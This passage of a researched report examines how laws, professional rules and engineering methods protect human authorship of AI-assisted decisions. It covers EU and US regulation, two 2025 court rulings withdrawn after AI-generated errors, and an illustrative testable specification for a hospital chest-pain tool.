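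This ruling shifts the focus from who entered the decision to how much the score influenced it, which is much closer to the question of authorship. However, the court did not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself show strong influence, because people who judge every case carefully may also agree with a good score.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

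### Medical software and insurers in the United States

American law excludes some software from regulation as a medical device, partly based on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Congress created this exclusion in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

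Clinical decision support software must meet four criteria to avoid FDA regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. Software that fails a criterion can still be legal, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA then regulates it as "device" decision support. The chest-pain software would probably be a device if it interpreted the electrocardiogram itself.

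According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the clinician should receive relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. Under a strict reading, a summary that leaves out tonight's nursing entries would have to disclose the omission.

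The criterion has two weaknesses in protecting professional judgement. It depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians never review anything. "The basis" is also ambiguous, because it may cover only the facts the software used and not those it left out, such as the walk to the toilet. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds that the new guidance more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. A single recommendation is sensible when only one treatment is suitable, but it gives clinicians less to compare.

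Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

This rule is stronger than a power to override because it specifies what the human has to consider, though not for how long or how carefully. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A reviewer working at that speed could not meaningfully comply with California's rule, but a regulator would need the time records to prove it.

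California's September 2026 law against AI-only firing decisions, like Article 22 of the GDPR, raises the question of how much a manager must contribute before a decision no longer counts as made by the software.

### Lawyers, judges and journal authors

Professional rules mostly concern the person whose name is on the work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must give its output an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. They must also consult the client before AI output influences a significant decision in the case, which gives the person affected some protection. The Association's opinions are advisory, and each state's courts and regulators enforce their own rules.

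Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". This makes clear who answers for a judgment, but a judge could accept that responsibility for a text she had barely read. American federal courts have had temporary guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. According to a memorandum quoted in Neals (2025), the guidance aims to allow experimentation with AI "while preserving the integrity and independence of the federal courts". Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' administrative office, told the Senate that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends independently verifying everything AI generates.

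Medical journals have the most explicit definition of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to meet all four of these criteria:

- make a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data
- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work

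The committee does not allow a chatbot to be an author, because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. People who used AI must disclose it. The committee does not say what counts as a "substantial" contribution, and journals depend largely on authors to report their own contributions honestly.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued one of them on 30 June, in a securities lawsuit over the company CorMedix. On 22 July a defence lawyer wrote to the court about errors in the ruling. It contained made-up case quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*.

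Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case that the Jackson Federation of Teachers and others brought against state officials. The defendants asked him to clarify or correct the order, and the court replaced it on 23 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two rulings, including misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and fake quotes attributed to defendants.

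On 6 October, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and called on them to restore the original rulings to the public record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*).

Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the case file. Both judges said the published text was an early draft that had skipped their chambers' usual reviews, but neither said whether he had read it before it was published.

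Both also declined to restore the original to the public record, because someone might mistake it for a citable ruling. In August, Wingate's court had described the errors as "clerical". Wingate told Conrad that the word meant a failure to confirm certain information, and that the errors did not concern the core legal reasoning or the judgment.

Wingate may well have decided the case himself, since a judge can settle the result and leave the drafting to a clerk. But a court's reasons are part of what it issues. Re explains that a judgment's meaning often depends on the accompanying opinion, and that much of a precedent's content comes from the reasons around it. He calls clerks' drafts "ratified rationalizations", meaning that someone else writes the justification and the judge officially endorses it afterwards. By both judges' accounts, these drafts did not go through the review in which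 a judge could have properly endorsed the reasons. The rulings therefore had a court's authority, but the court had not adopted the reasons in them.

The judge's name on each ruling did not prevent the errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants found them in both cases. Lawyers who lose a ruling know the case well and have a strong motive to check every line, yet the CorMedix opinion stood for about three weeks. No opposing lawyer reads a patient's discharge note, so a similar error there could easily go unnoticed.

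The judges chose different remedies. Neals has now put in writing his earlier verbal ban on using generative AI for legal research and drafting. The intern broke the verbal ban, so a written one may not be enough. The ban's exact scope is also unclear, because AI is now built into ordinary research tools, as Neals acknowledges, and into the citation checker his clerks use. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of every case cited.

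Printed cases should quickly expose an invented precedent. But neither remedy requires the judge to work out his reasons before reading a draft, so both protect the accuracy of his rulings better than his authorship of them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reports that Grassley, responding to the explanations, credited the judges with taking corrective measures. He thought it ultimately did not matter which employee had made the mistake, since a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He was right that the judges had to answer for the rulings, but holding them accountable afterwards could not make the reasoning their own when they had not considered it.

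### What the rules protect

| Rule | What it mainly protects | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Final say and understanding of the system | How well oversight has to work |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseer's competence, authority and support | How much support is "necessary" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for the affected person | How much detail is "meaningful" |
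| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement and a chance to contest | How strongly a score may influence a human |
| FDA's criteria for decision support | Understanding of a recommendation | Whether clinicians have time to review it |
| California's medical necessity rule | Final say by a clinician who considers the patient | How careful the review must be |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Understanding, and a lawyer who answers for the work | How much checking is "appropriate" |
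| Guidance to judges in England and Wales | A name to hold responsible | How much of the work the judge must do |
| Medical journals' criteria | Contribution and accountability together | What contribution is "substantial" |

The final say and a name on the record are the easiest of these to provide and to prove. For the final say, a hospital needs only an approval button and a log of its use. A named professional had the final say when the man with chest pain was discharged, and this did not help him, although his family would at least know whom to ask.

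Rules about what professionals must understand require more, but most of them concern the AI system rather than the patient or client. A physician could know the software's error rate, training data and intended use without knowing what triggers a patient's pain. California's rule is an exception because it requires the reviewer to consider the individual patient.

A right to reasons protects the affected person most directly, but it does not ensure that anyone held those reasons when the decision was made. Under Article 86, the deployer provides the explanation, so a hospital or benefits office could have software write a clear account of a decision that no employee had thought about. The account might help the person contest the decision, but, like the discharge note, it would give reasons that nobody had acted on.

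These protections can also work against each other. Under the GDPR, the person affected by a decision loses the special rights in Article 22 once a human contributes enough to it, even if that human never explains the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap, because it covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output.

The journal editors' criteria come closest to professional authorship. Under them, a medical journal would not list the physician who clicked "accept" on the discharge note as an author of a research paper, even though the same level of involvement was enough for her to discharge a patient. She approved the final version and her signature made her accountable for it, but she contributed nothing substantial and did not review the text critically. An author must meet every criterion, so her approval could not make up for the missing contribution.

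## How can agency and authorship be written as testable requirements?

Laws require hospitals to provide "effective" oversight and "necessary" support but don't define those words. A hospital that wants its physicians to be the authors of their decisions needs requirements that state what a system or workflow must do and are precise enough to test.

Many existing rules about AI are too vague to test. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents typically give users rights in the output and make them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Treude found that such duties rarely appear in the product itself, so a programmer may see them only when opening an account. A hospital policy that "the clinician must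 review all AI output" is also too vague to test.

The design criteria for AI agents that Paimann and colleagues drew up at SAP come closer to being testable. One is that a human always has to confirm before an agent takes a critical decision. A tester could check this once somebody had listed the critical decisions, but "always" makes no allowance for emergencies. Another is that an agent's output "is accurate", which nobody can test without an acceptable error rate. A usable requirement needs a trigger, a threshold and exceptions.

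### From a value to a requirement

Values such as privacy or autonomy are too general to guide a designer directly. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes two steps that make them usable. Conceptualisation settles what a value means, and specification translates that meaning into norms and requirements for a particular setting.

His example is a health app that has to protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible. If it means control, users must be able to choose who sees their data and change their minds later. If it means sharing information only where people consider it appropriate, such as with a doctor but not an employer, the designers first have to find out what people consider appropriate. The meaning of authorship also varies, and a hospital that equates it with having the final say will buy only an override button.

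Van de Poel arranges the results in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The norms state what respecting a value involves in a given context. Designers can work down from a value, or start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for. A hospital that asks this about a box labelled "I have reviewed this summary" may find that the box exists to protect the hospital legally.

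IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farm-technology project, applies the hierarchy to autonomy. One norm is to avoid steering users' decisions, and the sample requirements include showing every available option with its pros and cons. The guide adds that the levels cannot be deduced from one another. The chest-pain software, for example, could list the pros and cons of discharge and admission and still leave the physician choosing between its arguments without having seen the patient. A hierarchy lets people see and dispute the judgement behind each step, but it cannot show that the judgement was right.

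### IEEE 7000-2021

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, sets out a process for carrying values through an engineering project. Managers and engineers work with selected stakeholders to identify and rank ethical values. They then keep those values traceable through the system's operating plan, its ethical requirements and the design measures that address ethical risks (IEEE, 2021).

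This traceability helps when someone later wants to simplify the system. Suppose a manager proposes removing a prompt because it takes physicians forty seconds per patient. If the hospital has kept the link, the manager can see which value the prompt serves and who asked for it. Otherwise, removing the prompt seems only to save time.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, report that various case studies have tested the approach. Both belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, so independent evaluations would be more convincing. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), they listed measuring how ethical a system is as one of the challenges. Van de Poel thinks there are still no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values, and few good examples of anyone applying such approaches from start to finish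 and systematically evaluating the result.

The same text became an international standard in November 2022, as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). According to its notices, use is voluntary and following it does not amount to complying with the law. It standardises a process, so a hospital could follow every step and still choose a weak requirement.

### Rules of the form "when, then, unless"

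Requirements written in ordinary prose can contradict each other without anyone noticing. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) write requirements in a restricted language that software can check. Each rule requires the system to respond to an event in a specified way, often within a time limit, unless a stated exception applies.

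They propose a five-stage process. Developers list what the system can perceive and do, agree on rules with the people affected, check the rules for faults, build them into the system, and verify that it obeys them. If a stage cannot succeed even after revision, the project stops, which they count as a good outcome.

Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

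- When a smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within those four minutes.

The person's assent is a measurable proxy for autonomy. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and a smoke detector sounds one minute later. The robot must call by minute three but must not call until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. That removes the contradiction but weakens the person's refusal, because after a minute the rule would no longer stop the robot from calling. An exception for smoke alarms would be better, and the paper's description of how the robot would run gives the alarm priority.

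The rule about falls has a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help for the person who needs it most. The researchers therefore apply the ban on calling without assent only when the person is responsive, which means the robot must also be able to check whether they are, for example by asking "Are you okay?" Checking software can find both faults before anyone builds the robot, and it can also test a proposed design against the rules. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the software produced a sequence of events in which the call came too late.

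Such methods could prove that the chest-pain software withholds its recommendation until the physician has entered a plan, but not that she thought about the plan.

### Assurance cases

Engineers use an assurance case to show why they are confident in a claim that no single test can establish, most often that a system is safe. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then point to the part that seems weak.

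Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, tried this with Dora, a system that telephones patients after cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Their top claim was that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use. They supported it with claims about benefits, risks of harm and constraints on people's autonomy, each with a table showing how these were distributed across groups. They also had to show that the overall distribution was fair.

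Across four workshops, this revealed a risk to frontline clinicians' autonomy that the team had not expected. The participants were the paper's authors, three of whom worked for Dora's developer, and they planned further workshops with more of the people affected. An argument about what those people could reasonably object to depends on hearing from them.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors six dimensions for assessing AI applications, one of which is "autonomy and control". For each area of risk, the assessor sets objectives and criteria, examines the measures taken and reaches an overall judgement.

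### A specification for the chest-pain case

The hierarchy, the IEEE process, the rule language and assurance cases are all published methods, although assurance cases are used much more often for safety than for ethics. The norms, requirements and thresholds below only illustrate how the methods fit together. No hospital has tested them, and another department could reasonably choose different numbers.

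Freedom from external determination, relational responsibility and authorship lead to five norms:

- **Own assessment** (freedom): the physician assesses the patient before the software's conclusion can settle the matter.
- **No arbitrary power** (freedom): nobody can overrule or punish her judgement at will.
- **Reasons in time** (responsibility): the patient hears the reasons while he can still question them.
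- **Honest record** (authorship): the note gives the reasons on which she acted.
- **Effective decision** (authorship): her decision determines what happens to the patient, and no earlier step makes it for her.

The table adds one requirement that serves patient safety, because a real specification has to fit alongside other values.

| Requirement | Norm served | Test | Illustrative threshold | Exception |
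|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first: when the estimated risk is 1 to 5 per cent, the physician records a provisional plan and a reason before the summary or recommendation appears | Own assessment | Compare times in the log | 98% of these patients | The patient needs treatment within minutes |
| Changed facts: physicians change their plan when a decisive fact changes but the software's output does not | Own assessment | 100 pairs of simulated patients | Right plan for both patients in 92 pairs | Facts that a competent colleague would not have found |
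| Enough time: the rota allows 23 minutes of physician time per patient | Own assessment | Divide physician minutes by patients seen | 95% of shifts | A declared major incident |
| Safe disagreement: nobody cancels an admission without speaking to the physician, and managers query agreement with the software as often as disagreement | No arbitrary power | Review all cancellations and compare query rates | No silent cancellations, and rates within 5 percentage points | The patient chooses to leave |
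| Open reasons: before going home, the patient hears the main facts and reasons and can correct them | Reasons in time | Telephone 50 patients a month | 45 can give the main reason and say whom to ask | The patient cannot take part, so the physician speaks to a representative |
| Own reasons: the note contains only reasons that the physician entered or confirmed one by one | Honest record | Compare 100 notes with her entries | At most 2 notes contain any other reason | A colleague writes the note in an emergency and signs as its writer |
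| Nothing final: an AI agent leaves cancellations, prescriptions and bed releases as drafts until the physician decides | Effective decision | 200 simulated discharges | No final action before her decision | Steps that anyone can easily undo, such as a clinic booking |
| Urgent results: the software alerts the physician to a dangerous test result within two minutes | Patient safety | Send 100 test results through the system | 99 arrive in time | She is already acting on the result |

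Written as a rule, "plan first" would require the system to hold a recommendation when it is ready and the risk is intermediate, until the physician has recorded a plan. If the patient needs treatment within minutes, the system would show the recommendation at once.

The band from 1 to 5 per cent includes patients on both sides of the software's 2 per cent threshold. A physician who sees the prompt can therefore infer that the case is uncertain, but not what the software recommends. An omitted fact could also push an estimate out of the band, so the software should ask for a plan for a random one in twenty patients outside it.

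"Changed facts" is the only requirement in the table that directly tests whether the physicians' own reasons make a difference. Suppose the hospital wants to be fairly sure that the physicians would succeed in at least 85 per cent of such pairs. They would have to succeed in about 92 of 100, because a score of 85 is compatible with a true rate from about 77 to 91 per cent. Few physicians could find time for 100 pairs each, so the result describes the group.

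"Nothing final" uses two tactics that Safin and Balta (2026) describe in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. Drafts keep an agent's actions easy to reverse, and a checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step whatever it has produced. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation, in which the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalation would not have protected the man with chest pain, because an agent working from a summary without the nurse's note would have had no reason to ask for help.

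On the night the patient came in, his estimated risk of 1.5 per cent would have triggered "plan first". The physician would have had to talk to him or read the original notes, or else make up a plan from the normal test results. If she had made one up, "open reasons" would have given him a second chance to correct her when she told him that his pain came only at rest.

She would still have been responsible for twelve patients at once, which at 23 minutes each is more than four and a half hours of work. The rota requirement might still have been met, because a quiet morning can offset a midnight rush in a shift's average. A limit on the number of undecided patients per physician might work better.

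The hospital could then assemble an assurance case. Its top claim would be that physicians author the discharges they sign, and the five norms would be the supporting claims. The simulated pairs, logs, telephone calls and reviewed notes would be the evidence. A critic could point out that physicians may be more alert in a simulation than at three in the morning, or that the calls miss patients who died. The hospital would then have to provide better evidence or make a more modest claim.

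### When two requirements conflict

Suppose the man's second blood test shows heart damage before the physician has recorded a plan. The software's usual alert reads "Abnormal heart test: admit". The "urgent results" requirement says the software must send the alert within two minutes, but "plan first" forbids it to show the recommendation to admit him. The exception for patients who need treatment within minutes may not apply, because he could be stable.

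Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values, and each suggests a different solution here. The hospital could optimise by measuring delayed alerts and influenced judgements on one scale and finding the best balance, but nobody knows how many seconds of delay an independent judgement is worth. It could accept a satisfactory level of both, for instance by allowing ten minutes for the alert, though that would make the patient wait for no medical reason. It could look for a new design, such as sending the alert to a nurse who repeats the electrocardiogram while the physician finishes her assessment.

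The remaining option, respecification, is the best one in this case. "Plan first" is meant to keep the software's conclusion from replacing the physician's, and a blood result is a fact about the patient that she needs to reach her own. The requirement should therefore cover recommendations, risk estimates and summaries but not test results. The alert would read "Abnormal heart test" and leave out "admit". The physician would get the result just as quickly and would still have to decide what to do about it.

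Some conflicts are between people, as when managers think 23 minutes per patient is too long and physicians think it is too short. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can reflect the views of the powerful and neglect those of less visible people. Patients with chest pain will not be represented in the negotiation unless the hospital invites some former patients, and night nurses will miss a meeting held at ten in the morning.

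### How specifications fail

A hospital can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. The examples below are predictions about the invented hospital and not research findings.

Mandatory reasons can become boilerplate. After a month of "plan first", physicians may type "low risk, normal tests" for every patient. To detect this, a colleague could try to match ten recorded reasons, with names removed, to the ten patients' notes. Guessing would give one correct match on average, so a score near one means the reasons contain almost no information about individual patients. The department should then ask something more specific or drop the question.

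A quota for overrides encourages needless disagreement. Suppose the software makes 80 errors in 1,000 recommendations and physicians have good grounds to overrule 40 of them, leaving 40 errors. If the hospital requires 100 overrides as proof of independence, physicians must find another 60. Unless some of these happen to correct the remaining errors, each turns a right decision into a wrong one, and the total rises to 100 errors. The hospital should set neither a minimum nor a maximum number of overrides. It should measure whether physicians can tell good advice from bad, using simulated cases with known answers in which some recommendations are sound and others are wrong.

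Managers could use the logs that prove compliance to monitor workers. In the white paper by van de Poel and colleagues, Víctor Muñoz Sanz describes automated greenhouses where wearable devices record workers' data and performance rankings prompt them to compete. A bed manager with access to the "plan first" log could rank physicians by how long they take or how often they admit patients, which would undermine "safe disagreement". Managers should therefore see only figures for the whole department. The physician and a patient-safety reviewer could see individual entries, and the hospital could delete the detailed timings after 90 days. The physician's reasons would stay in the medical record because the patient may need them later.

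Finally, a measurable proxy can replace the ideal it was meant to serve. In the same white paper, Simon Parkin gives the example of a browser warning that counts as successful if it stops someone from visiting a risky website, even if they never buy the concert tickets they wanted. Similarly, a hospital could report that 98 per cent of plans came first while its physicians were no better at noticing what the software had missed.

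One safeguard is to report each figure about procedure with one that measures its purpose, so that nobody sees the "plan first" rate without the "changed facts" result. Another is to look twice a year for patients whose care met every requirement but whose families still could not find out the reasons for the decision. If the hospital finds several, the specification is incomplete. Staff should also ask what each requirement is for and remove any that no longer serves its purpose.

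### Does agency depend too much on context?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can turn autonomy into a list of requirements. Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, argues that the meaning of autonomy varies with context and changes with technology, and that discussions of it tend to overlook institutions and collective life. If people have to negotiate what they expect of autonomy in each setting, then simply deriving universal measures from abstract norms "will not do".

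According to the white paper, many technologies for disabled people are designed on the assumption that autonomy means living as much as possible like someone without a disability. A device built on that assumption could pass every test and still impose a way of life its users never wanted. "Plan first" is likewise designed for a physician who decides alone. On a ward where a consultant, two junior doctors and a nurse work out the plan in conversation, it is unclear who should type it or what the typing would show.

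Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they regard knowing when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem.

Requirements can secure the conditions for agency without defining agency itself. Legal systems had no agreed theory of justice when they barred judges from hearing their relatives' cases. They needed to know only that such hearings were unlikely to be fair. Similarly, a hospital can forbid secret cancellations without settling what self-government is. The white paper supports this approach, concluding that human autonomy becomes a reality only if the proper conditions are met.

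People can also agree on a requirement while disagreeing about the value behind it. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. A physician may support "safe disagreement" because she resents needing permission for her decisions, a patient because he wants the doctor who examined him to make the final decision, and the hospital's insurer because silent cancellations lead to lawsuits.

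The reply has limits. Any choice of conditions favours some view of agency, and the eight requirements clearly favour one in which an individual considers an individual patient. All the conditions can also be met while the physician is thinking about something else, so the specification needs at least one test of how she judges, even though that test will be the most expensive to run.

Alfrink's position also leaves room for requirements. He recommends several features for AI systems, including ways for people to override them, information about how they work, interfaces that do not manipulate, and support for collective autonomy. He also wants the people affected to negotiate what autonomy should mean in their setting. A hospital can combine requirements with this negotiation if it treats a specification from elsewhere as a draft, lets its own staff and patients change the requirements as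 well as the numbers in them, and sets a date for revising them.

An experienced physician might still object that "plan first" is a form of external determination, because the hospital is forcing her to think in a particular order. The requirement does restrict her, but unlike the secret policy on admissions, it is open, it has a reason she can examine, and she can challenge it. If she does as well on the simulated pairs when she sees the recommendation first, the department should consider exempting her.
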